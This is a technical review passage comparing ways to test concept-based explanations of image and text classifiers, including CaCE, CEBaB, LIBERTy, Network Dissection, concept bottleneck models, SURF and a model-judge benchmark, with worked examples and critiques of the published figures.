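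### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this comparison into a definition. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a classifier with output y(x),

CaCE(C, y) = E[y(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[y(x) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average over inputs. The notation do(C = 1), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means someone makes the concept present in every input and leaves all other concepts unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare inputs that already have the concept with inputs that don't. Goyal and colleagues call that simpler quantity the conditional expectation baseline.

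Their example is a network that recognises bicycles, with data in which bicycles and cars have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs show a car, and bicycles appear in 45 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50, which gives that correlation. Suppose also that the network ignores cars and outputs 0.9 if there is a bicycle and 0.1 if there isn't.

| Comparison | Mean output with cars | Mean output without cars | Difference |
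|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the photographs by whether they show a car | (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.82 | (5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Add cars to all 100, then remove them from all 100 | (50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.5 | (50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 100 = 0.5 | 0 |

Sorting compares different streets, and the streets with cars have more bicycles. Editing compares each street with itself.

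A CaCE of zero still doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the concept, because effects can cancel out. If cars raised the output by 0.2 in daylight and lowered it by 0.2 at night, and half the photographs showed night scenes, the average would be zero even though cars changed every output. The difference for each pair is therefore worth keeping along with the average.

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV with the true effect on data they could edit exactly. On BARS, a dataset of coloured bars, they trained a network on data in which 90% of one class was red and 90% of the other green. Colour had a TCAV score of 1.0, though the network's predictions didn't change when the colour did. They also pasted an object, always at the same size and place, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these scenes because networks confuse them, and with scenes that are easy to tell apart,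 the network learnt to ignore the object.

| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | True effect on "bathroom" | Conditional baseline | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The baseline is too high every time. It is less clear that TCAV is also too high, as Goyal and colleagues say, because a small positive effect on most inputs would correctly produce a TCAV score of 0.72. The result on the bars is better evidence against TCAV because the true effect there was zero.

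### A longer step along the concept direction

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau and colleagues (2021) proposed a variant of TCAV and built a dataset of edited images for testing such methods. The dataset, Textured Fashion MNIST, adds textures to small greyscale pictures of clothes. Because a program adds the textures, it can also produce the same garment with a different texture. Pfau and colleagues treated the resulting change in the classifier's output as the truth when judging explanations.

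Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), differs from TCAV in two ways. It takes a step of finite size η along the concept direction and measures what happens to the output:

h(f(x) + ηv) − h(f(x))

As in the TCAV formula, f(x) is the activations at the chosen layer, v is the CAV and h is the rest of the network. TCAV uses only the slope at the starting point, which can be misleading if the network isn't linear. Suppose the next operation replaces negative activations with zero and the relevant activation is −0.5. The slope is zero, so TCAV shows no positive influence, but a step of 2 raises the result by 1.5.

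RCAV also replaces TCAV's t-test with a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels give a score as extreme as the real one. Extra runs can make a negligible deviation significant in the t-test, but extra shuffles only make the permutation test's p-value more precise.

A longer step doesn't help if the CAV points the wrong way. Suppose a layer's first activation is the concept plus some background noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Adding the concept changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). But a linear classifier separates the examples best by subtracting the noise, which gives (1, −1). If the class score equals the second activation, the concept has no effect on it, yet every step along the CAV lowers the score. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating Neural Space* that the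 usual CAVs diverge from the true direction in controlled settings. The pattern-CAVs they propose instead stayed aligned with it. Editing the input avoids the problem because the network computes the new activations from the edited input.

### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

Anyone who can write can edit a text, so researchers could collect counterfactual pairs for language on a large scale. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) good, bad or unmentioned, while keeping everything else the same. The full dataset has 15,089 texts. Other workers gave each text one to five stars, and the team trained classifiers to predict that rating.

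The pairs also show why human ratings can't be used as the correct answers when testing explanations of a classifier. When the service went from bad to good, people's ratings rose by an average of 0.98 stars, but the predictions of BERT, a language model from 2018, rose by 1.42. For food, the two figures were almost the same, at 1.84 and 1.90. An explanation of BERT that put the effect of service at 0.98 stars would therefore be wrong, even though it matched the human ratings.

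Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods, including TCAV, with a simple matching baseline. The baseline estimates how the classifier's output would change if a review described better food. It finds another real review that describes better food and has the same predicted values for the other aspects, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. The baseline was best at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. Only INLP and S-Learner equalled it on any measure. INLP removes a concept from the activations, and S-Learner predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels.

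The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage, though. The adapted version ignores the direction of the change, so it gives the same result whether the food gets better or worse. The baseline has both the direction and the predicted aspects. CEBaB is therefore good evidence that matching is worth trying first, but weaker evidence that CAVs are uninformative.

### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

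A crowdworker who edits a review is guessing how it would have read if the meal had been different. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace this guess with a calculation. They write a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from its causes and random noise. A large language model then turns the concepts into text.

One of their three models describes nurses. It numbers the departments from 0 (family practice) to 3 (emergency) and computes a nurse's department by rounding

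0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

with results limited to that range. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and race is 0 for African American nurses. Suppose an African American man has a noise value of 0.7. The sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. To find his counterfactual as a woman, the program keeps the noise at 0.7, sets gender to 0 and calculates again. The sum is now 1.1, which puts her in department 1, intensive care. Other concepts that depend on gender, such as the type of nursing licence, go through the same recalculation.

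GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, writes both texts from these values. For both, it also receives the same persona, with details such as hobbies, and the same structural template. The team turns off random word choice because otherwise the second text might tell an entirely different story.

| Dataset | Texts | What the classifier predicts | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews between a nurse and a personnel officer | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
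| Disease detection | Posts about symptoms on a medical forum | The disease | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements by applicants | Weak, qualified or outstanding | 998 |

The texts average more than 300 words, and each model has at least eight concepts. Toker and colleagues explained three small models they trained for each task (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two larger ones they used without further training (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o).

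The table shows two measures, each averaged over the datasets and models. Error distance averages three comparisons between the estimated and true changes in the class probabilities, and a perfect score is 0. Order-faithfulness is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes raises a class's probability more. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | How it estimates the counterfactual | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
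|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds texts with similar activations in a network trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds texts with similar general-purpose sentence representations | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Like FT Match, but without training for the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
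| CF Gen | Has Gemini 1.5 Pro, another language model, edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease detection only) | Erases the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

FT Match leads partly because one of the classifiers it was tested on resembles the model it uses for matching. It finds similar texts with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task, and its error was only 0.16 when the classifier was also a DeBERTa network. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.53 for Approx. Someone explaining another company's large model should expect results closer to those for GPT-4o.

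Toker and colleagues tested TCAV only as part of ConceptShap, which divides the credit for a prediction among the CAVs. They evaluated ConceptShap on whole datasets instead of single texts. For both Qwen-2.5 on workplace violence and DeBERTa on disease detection, only one of ConceptShap's top three concepts was among the true top three.

Edits by a language model had done better than matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because CEBaB's reference texts are themselves edits, which a language model can imitate. Matching may have a similar advantage here, because the matching methods choose from texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same causal model as the reference texts, whereas Gemini's edits were not produced that way. Toker and colleagues also seem to have chosen the wrong prompt. They say that the best results came from telling Gemini which concepts could change as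 a result of the edit, but in their table, telling it to keep all other concepts fixed did better (an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57, and order-faithfulness of 0.58 instead of 0.54). The difference is too small to change the ranking.

LIBERTy's counterfactuals often change several concepts on purpose, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know which concepts a classifier uses. In the example, the nurse's gender and department both change, so a classifier that used only the department would still show an effect of gender. This total effect is legitimate to measure, but a classifier uses a concept only if changing that concept alone changes the output. The same framework could measure this by having GPT-4o rewrite the text with a new gender and the old department.

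The distinction also matters for the finding that some large models are insensitive to demographic concepts, which Toker and colleagues attribute to safeguards added late in training. In CV screening, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.42, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for the three trained models. But for workplace violence, its sensitivity was 0.72, the highest of the five models. Race affects a nurse's department, licence and seniority in the causal model, so neither figure measures how GPT-4o would respond to a change of race alone.

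### What else changes with the edit

An edit meant to change one concept may change others. Abraham and colleagues checked for this by having five workers label the aspects in each text. In 99% of cases, the majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. But this check can only detect changes in the four aspects. One pair in their sample changes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The edit was meant to remove a negative opinion of the ambiance, and most workers agreed that the second sentence no longer expressed one. The edit also turned a one-star review into a five-star review, and the dataset counts the whole four-star difference as an effect of ambiance.

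Two people can also carry out the same instruction differently. In 176 cases in CEBaB, two workers edited the same review with the same goal, and the ratings of most of these pairs differ by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues consider this a minor problem, which is true for averages. But their main measure compares effects one review at a time, and one star is about the average effect of improving the service.

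For images, the editor is usually a generative model, which can learn the correlations that the edit is meant to remove. If Goyal and colleagues' generator had learnt that bicycles come with cars, it might add a car whenever they asked for a bicycle. They propose two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and on coloured digits the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a dummy concept that they had added to images at random should have almost no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. They warn that passing these checks doesn't prove an estimate correct. The dummy check is easy to pass because the concept is unrelated to everything else in the picture, so it can't reveal whether the generator mixes up concepts that occur together.

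Generators also leave traces, such as a slight blur, that a classifier may respond to. Goyal and colleagues estimated a concept's effect in two ways, by comparing an original picture with a generated one and by comparing two generated pictures. In the bathroom experiment with the most uneven data, the true effect was 0.69. The first method gave an estimate of 0.35, and the second gave 0.65. Traces may not explain the whole gap, but they affect the two comparisons differently because two pictures from the same generator are likely to share them. A useful control would be to run the original through the generator without changing the concept. Any change in the classifier's output would then be due to the generator, and the control needs no expert.

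It is harder to tell whether an edited input resembles the inputs a classifier will receive in use. Pfau and colleagues limited the risk by keeping their edits small. In the bathroom experiment, the network's training images had included pasted objects. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs might respond to a pasted object's sharp outline, and the tester would record that as an effect of the object. CEBaB's edits vary widely in size, with one group changing about 28% of the characters and another about 77%. LIBERTy's texts are the same kind that the three models were trained on, but they may be unlike the patients' own words that a hospital used to train its classifier.

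The amount of human work these checks take depends on the subject. CEBaB paid 25 cents per edit and 35 cents for ten ratings, which comes to about $3,200 for the edits and $2,600 for the star ratings, and none of the 254 workers needed special knowledge. LIBERTy needs people only to check the texts. Thirteen graduates made 2,057 judgements and rated the plausibility of the pairs at 4.44 out of 5. They found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 84.7% in CV screening, probably because GPT-4o tends to leave out sensitive details. A classifier can't respond to a change of race that isn't in the text, so some of the low sensitivity to demographic concepts in that dataset may come from the texts rather than the classifiers.

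These graduates could judge whether a post mentions a headache, but a dermatologist would have to confirm that an edited picture of a mole has lost its pigment network without its border or colours changing too. Software can do the editing, so the expert only has to judge finished pairs. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), for example, generate varied counterfactual images and have a human annotator assess them. The number of pairs still limits how small an effect the test can rule out, even if the classifier's output never changes.

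## What can be tested when the classifier's reasons are unknown?

Often the person who wants a classifier explained had no control over its training data and can't easily make convincing edits to its inputs. In such cases, researchers instead compare explanations with photographs in which people have labelled the concepts, or check whether the numbers in an explanation reproduce the classifier's output. The second test needs no concept labels. These tests can expose bad explanations, but they don't provide ground truth about the classifier's reasons.

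### What the labelled photographs contain

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged five image collections into Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Most of its labels for objects, parts and materials mark exact pixels. Texture and scene labels apply to a whole photograph, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel on a black cat's leg therefore has three labels, "cat", "leg" and "black". A later paper on the same method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts 1,197 concepts, each with at least ten images. The number of images per concept varies widely, averaging 38 for a scene and 59,250 for a colour.

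Broden takes its scene labels and many of its object and part labels from ADE20K, which researchers also use by itself. For a narrower subject, they often use CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Tests on CUB typically use 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as "striped wing", and the dataset also marks the centres of 12 body parts in each photograph.

These labels describe the pictures, not the classifier's reasons. What they can show is whether some part of a network responds to a concept. Bau and colleagues tested this for single units, each of which produces a map of activations across the picture. They set a threshold for each unit that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. They then compared the region M above the threshold with the region L that the labels mark for a concept, adding up pixels over the whole dataset:

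IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this ratio is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since an overlap of eight pixels is enough when M and L have 100 pixels each. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit that responds perfectly to a concept missing from Broden will still get a low score.

One of their experiments shows that such a score has little to do with a network's reasons. They randomly rotated the activations of a 256-unit layer in a scene classifier, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network's outputs stay the same. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Agreement with labels can therefore fall sharply while the classifier's behaviour stays the same. TCAV doesn't have this particular problem, because a CAV would have rotated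 along with the activations.

### One network, two sets of photographs

A faithful explanation should depend on the classifier more than on the photographs used to produce it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It explains the same network twice, once with the 19,733 photographs of ADE20K and once with the 10,103 of Pascal, both parts of Broden.

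Their simplest method fits a regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20K | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
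| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

Both columns may correctly describe what goes with the network's answers in each collection. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed. But the two explanations can't both be complete accounts of why the network recognises a corn field.

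Network Dissection was also unstable. Of 123 units, about half got very different names from the two collections (the main text counts 60 and the appendix 69). Unit 239 was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Units that respond to two unrelated things explain few of these cases, since only 7 of the 69 passed the 0.04 threshold for both names.

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in the two collections. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time on ADE20K and 88% on Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

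This is a serious warning about CAVs, but it is weaker evidence about TCAV scores, because the experiment compared directions and not scores. It used the last layer before the output, where a CAV scores 1 if its angle to the gradient is less than 90 degrees and 0 if it is more. Two CAVs at right angles to each other can therefore get the same score. Some of the difference between the CAVs may also come from the choice of examples and not from the collection, so it would help to know how similar two CAVs from separate halves of ADE20K are.

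Another experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues suggests how much the choice of probe photographs matters. They discarded the network's last layer and trained a new one to reproduce the network's own answers on those photographs. The discarded layer would have matched every answer, but the new one matched only 63.7% with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20K. If a method with access to all the network's features can't recover its behaviour from these photographs, one restricted to the labelled concepts is unlikely to do better. They therefore recommend probe photographs that resemble the classifier's training data.

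They also question whether the network could have learnt the concepts. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises beds and infers the room from them, which is odd if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They measured difficulty by average precision, which shows how consistently a model ranks the right pictures above the others, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On CUB it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the bird species. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) by toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

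The comparison is biased against the concepts, because a whole network was trained on the scenes, while the concepts got only a linear classifier on another network's features, in some cases with little more than ten positive examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. That seems too strong, because a network that misses most toilets can still use the ones it detects. Their advice to avoid hard concepts is still sound, because if a linear classifier can't find a concept in a layer, nobody knows what the concept's CAV represents.

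### A bill that is no longer there

A concept can also look easy to recognise because the network recognises something else. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, found this in concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named concepts and then use only those predictions to choose the class, so the explanation is part of the model. The researchers trained the concept-predicting part on CUB and then removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. The model still predicted with high confidence that the bill was black, shorter than the head and of the "all-purpose" shape. It still predicted two of these concepts with high confidence after they removed the whole head.

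This is one edited photograph, and a bird without a head is unlike anything in the training data. But the model could plausibly have learned to predict a black bill from any feature that goes with black bills, because the training labels record that a bird has one without marking where it is. Heidemann and colleagues looked for this on a larger scale. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on test pictures with both or neither concept to accuracy on pictures with only one. For strongly correlated pairs, accuracy was clearly lower on the pictures with only one. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal this because it has the same correlations as the training data.

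They measured the effect precisely with generated scenes of three-dimensional shapes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of triangles) always appeared together. On a test set where they appeared independently, the model detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. It had learnt to recognise the torus and used it as a stand-in for the icosphere. With plenty of training data, this happened only at correlations of about 0.9 or more. With less data, weaker correlations were enough, so the risk is greater where labels are scarce.

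Removing a concept from a picture can also contradict the accuracy comparison. In a model trained on German traffic signs, the numbers 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.64. On pictures with only one of them, accuracy was lower for the 2 and almost unchanged for the 1, so judging by labels alone, the model seemed to have learnt the 1 properly. Editing the pictures showed that it relied on the 2 instead, because deleting the 2 from a sign affected both predictions, while deleting the 1 hardly affected either.

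### Three measures of agreement

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turned agreement with CUB's labels into three measures. They applied them to post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which build the list of concepts from CAVs after the network has finished training. Write f(x) for the activations of picture x, cⱼ for the CAV of concept j and θⱼₖ for the weight that connects concept j to class k. The model computes

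concept value uⱼ(x) = cⱼ · f(x)

score of class k = Σⱼ θⱼₖ uⱼ(x) + a constant

The product θⱼₖ uⱼ(x) is what concept j contributes to the class score for this picture.

**Global importance** compares a concept's weights for all 200 species with the annotators' values for the same species. If Vⱼₖ, between 0 and 1, is the annotated value of concept j for species k, the measure is the cosine similarity of the two rows of numbers:

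G(j) = (θⱼ · Vⱼ) / (|θⱼ| |Vⱼ|)

Two variants replace the weights with the average concept values or with the products of the two.

**Existence** ranks the concepts by their contribution to the predicted class and checks the top l against the labels:

E(l) = (number of the top l concepts that the labels list for the picture) / l

**Location** uses the CAV to make a heat map for each top concept and checks whether the brightest region contains the centre of the right body part, such as the throat for "white throat":

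L(l) = (number of the top l concepts whose bright region contains that centre) / l

The model did badly on all three. Global importance ranged widely, and a noticeable number of concepts scored below zero, including "black eye colour" at −0.63. The top-ranked concept was present in only 49.3% of the test pictures and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For the top five concepts, the figures were 41.2% and 45.8%. For a photograph of an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top-ranked concept was "white throat".

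The location results depend on how large a region counts as bright. The last column shows how often a randomly placed point would fall into a region of that size.

| Share of the picture counted as bright | Contains the right centre (top concept) | Random point |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 33.4% | 25% |
| One half | 59.0% | 50% |

The heat maps were only slightly better than chance, and even that advantage may be due to photographers putting birds in the middle of the picture.

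A bottleneck model calculates the class score from the concepts' contributions, so as numbers the contributions are perfectly faithful. The low scores therefore cast doubt on the concepts' names. A direction called "white throat" seems to respond to something other than white throats, as the bill concepts did in Heidemann and colleagues' model. Aysel and colleagues similarly describe their measures as sanity checks that the model identifies the concepts correctly in the images.

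The measures are a poor test of faithfulness, especially when the classifier is bad. Suppose a classifier mistakes a pale branch behind a black-throated bird for a white throat and bases its answer on that. A faithful explanation would list "white throat" and highlight the branch. It would fail on existence because the throat is black, and on location because the branch isn't the throat. If the classifier made this mistake across the whole species, the explanation would also score lower on global importance. An explanation copied from a field guide would score higher, just as one copied from a textbook would have in the eye-disease example.

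A good classifier can also score lower on the existence measure because it relies on a concept's absence. If "white throat" has a value of −2 in a picture and a weight of −1.5 for the redstart, its contribution is +3, which could put it at the top of the ranking. The model would be correctly using the absence of a white throat as evidence for a redstart, but the measure would count this as a mistake.

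Global importance can also change without any change in the classifier's output. Suppose three species all have black eyes, so the annotations are (1, 1, 1), and the weights for "black eye" are (−2, −1, 0). The cosine similarity is −0.77. Adding 3 to each weight gives (1, 2, 3) and a similarity of 0.93. But this raises all three class scores by the same amount in any given picture, so the probabilities and predictions stay the same. A score of −0.63 for black eyes could therefore mean very little.

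### Reproducing the output from the explanation

The other approach ignores the labels and tests whether the explanation is enough to calculate what the classifier does. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) call their version Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. SURF is for methods that find concepts without labels, by looking for recurring directions in a network's activations. These methods give a few directions for each class and the importance of each direction, and people then try to name the directions by looking at pictures.

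SURF applies to a network's last layer, which is linear. If h is the list of activations and wᵢ the list of weights for class i, the class score, apart from a constant, is

yᵢ = wᵢ · h = |wᵢ| × (wᵢ/|wᵢ| · h)

The right-hand side already has the form of an explanation, with one direction of length one per class and the importance |wᵢ|. The surrogate, a simple stand-in for the layer, does the same calculation with the directions and importances from the explanation:

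ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ Pᵢₖ(h)

Here αᵢₖ is the importance of concept k for class i, and Pᵢₖ(h) is how strongly the concept is present in h according to the method. The surrogate needs no training. Kumar and Ahuja want it this simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader would have to do. A reader who needs another neural network to get from the explanation to the output hasn't understood much.

They measure the error in two ways, both over all classes. One is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over classes and pictures. The other first converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ and p̂ᵢ and calculates

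½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

averaged over the pictures. This is the share of the probability that ended up in the wrong class. If the network gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The top class is the same in both, so a test that looked only at the top class would find no error.

### Random concepts must score worse

A measure of faithfulness also needs testing, and for this Kumar and Ahuja have a known answer, because the layer's own weights are a perfect explanation of it. Replacing the importances with random numbers should make the score worse, and replacing the directions as well should make it worse still. They ran this check on SURF and two older measures, from ICE and ConceptShap, using a ResNet-50 network that recognises objects. Each cell shows how often the surrogate chose the same top class as the network,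 followed by the probability error.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptShap's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances | 97.5%, 0.862 | 100%, 0.000 | 9.0%, 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 1.3%, 0.883 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so random importances don't affect its score. ConceptShap's measure trains a small network, with about a million parameters, to reconstruct the activations from the concepts. This network can apparently compensate for meaningless directions, and the random explanation gets by far the best score on this measure.

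SURF passes, but the perfect explanation's zero error is guaranteed because the surrogate has the same form as the layer. The probability error barely differs between the right directions with random importances (0.862) and complete nonsense (0.883). The average score error separates them somewhat better (2.70 and 3.17).

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests, the most common alternative, by argument rather than by running the check on them. A deletion test removes concepts in order of their supposed importance, and the faster the classifier's accuracy falls, the more faithful the explanation is considered. Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting the relevant pixels grey or setting an activation to zero may leave part of the concept behind or damage others. The second is that the result may be unlike anything the network has processed, and a network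 can behave erratically on such inputs. Earlier researchers even modified a model so that tests of this kind failed to detect its reliance on an undesirable feature.

These are good reasons to distrust particular deletion tests, but not to give up on deletion. Removing the bill from a bird is a deletion test, and it revealed something that accuracy had not shown. Random concepts would be a useful control here too. If deleting random directions does as much damage as deleting the important ones, the test is measuring damage in general.

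SURF can't replace an intervention. In the two-activation network, the class score is three times the second activation, and stripes affect only the first. If the two activations are equal in every test picture, an explanation that gives the first an importance of 3 reproduces every output exactly, so its SURF error is zero even though the network doesn't use stripes. A large error shows that an explanation is incomplete or wrong, but a small error shows only that it reproduces the network's outputs on pictures like those in the test.

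### How the methods rank

Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods, with five concepts per class. In the supplement to the 2025 preprint of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, they say they sorted the training pictures by the network's answers instead of the correct labels because they wanted to explain the network even when it was wrong. The results below are for the same object-recognition network. The last row repeats the random explanation from the check, which had only one direction per class.

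| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Score error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns to rebuild activations from few directions | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | Like MCD, with a tool that outlines objects | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | Uses a group of directions for each concept | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | Splits activations into non-negative parts | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
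| CRAFT | Repeats such a split to get smaller parts | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptShap | Looks for concepts that preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | Uses a singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random | None | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

Four of the seven methods have a larger score error than the random explanation. ConceptShap and CDISCO do just as badly in the other columns, but ICE and CRAFT nearly always get the top class right, which no random explanation does.

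Some of their error may come from scale. SURF multiplies each concept by its importance, but CRAFT, for example, gets its importances from a sensitivity analysis, which isn't guaranteed to produce suitable multipliers. If a surrogate's scores were all ten times too small, the classes would still be in the right order, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. Scale can't be the whole problem, though, because the rank correlation between the surrogate's scores and the network's, which a common scale factor wouldn't affect, is only 0.07 for CRAFT and 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder.

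Even the best explanation leaves a good deal out. In a test on estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimate differed from the true age by 5.14 years. Adding concepts helped reliably only for MCD and HU-MCD. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although a deletion test in the paper that introduced HU-MCD had favoured HU-MCD.

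Kumar and Ahuja limit their claims to the last layer and recommend a separate test of whether people can understand the concepts. That test is essential because the perfect explanation in their check is a list of 2,048 weights per class, which nobody could read. SURF also doesn't evaluate TCAV, whose scores were never meant to add up to an output. It doesn't test whether a direction matches its name either.

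### Asking a panel of models

Since these explanations are meant for people to read, one option is to ask people which are good. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) did this and then set out to automate the judgments. Participants, mostly students, saw a photograph with the explanations of two concept bottleneck models. Each explanation consisted of the predicted class and up to five concepts with their weights. Three people judged each of 900 comparisons, choosing the more useful explanation or calling both equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, and 12.1% had no majority.

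The automated judges are five multimodal models (language models that also take images) with openly available weights. Each rates one explanation at a time from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds up the five ratings and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1:

q = (sum of the five ratings − 5) / 40

Asking the models to compare two explanations directly worked less well. Swapping the order of the explanations changed the answer in 17.2% to 33.2% of cases, depending on the model.

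| Comparisons included | Panel agrees with people | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| The same, and people were unanimous | 83.3% | 50% |
| People preferred one or called it a tie | 56.9% | 34.9% |

The panel clearly detects something that people care about. The figures are probably a little high, because Karadag and colleagues chose this scoring method from several based on its agreement with the same human judgements. With ties included, the best single model did slightly better than the panel, at 57.5%.

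The ranking built on the panel is less reliable. CaBM, which classifies images through written captions, came first on CUB and on a set of general photographs, with scores of 0.71 and 0.74. But CaBM wasn't in the human study, so nobody has checked whether people would rate it as highly as the panel did. On photographs of scenes, the top two methods were only 0.009 apart, less than half a point on the panel's 40-point range, and the comparison used only 100 pictures. The first-place methods on all three datasets also share authors with the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful.

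The ratings measure something other than accuracy, since V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy on the general photographs and the lowest rating. But they don't measure faithfulness, even though the judges' instructions include a criterion by that name. For that criterion, the judges decide whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance", which they can only do from general knowledge about birds or bedrooms. They see the picture, the correct class, the prediction and the explanation, but not the network's activations or how its output responds to a change.

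Suppose two classifiers both label a bird a redstart, one because of its black throat and the other because of the branch it sits on. The explanation "black throat, orange wing patches" would get the same rating for both, though it is false for the second. An accurate explanation of the second classifier, "thin branch, green leaves", would get a lower rating than the false one. Karadag and colleagues accept that a high rank doesn't prove an explanation faithful.

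People might not do better than the panel. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, 125 participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in a picture when they had eight to check, and 56.8% when they had 32. Those with eight concepts picked the network's answer from four choices 64.8% of the time, hardly more often than participants who had seen only example pictures (60.0%).

A control like the one for SURF would show how much the ratings depend on the classifier. One could keep the picture and the prediction but use the explanation from another classifier that gave the same answer. If the average rating stayed the same, the ratings would measure how well the concepts suit the picture, and any classifier could get a high rating by listing suitable concepts.

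## How is a concept library built when experts can label little?

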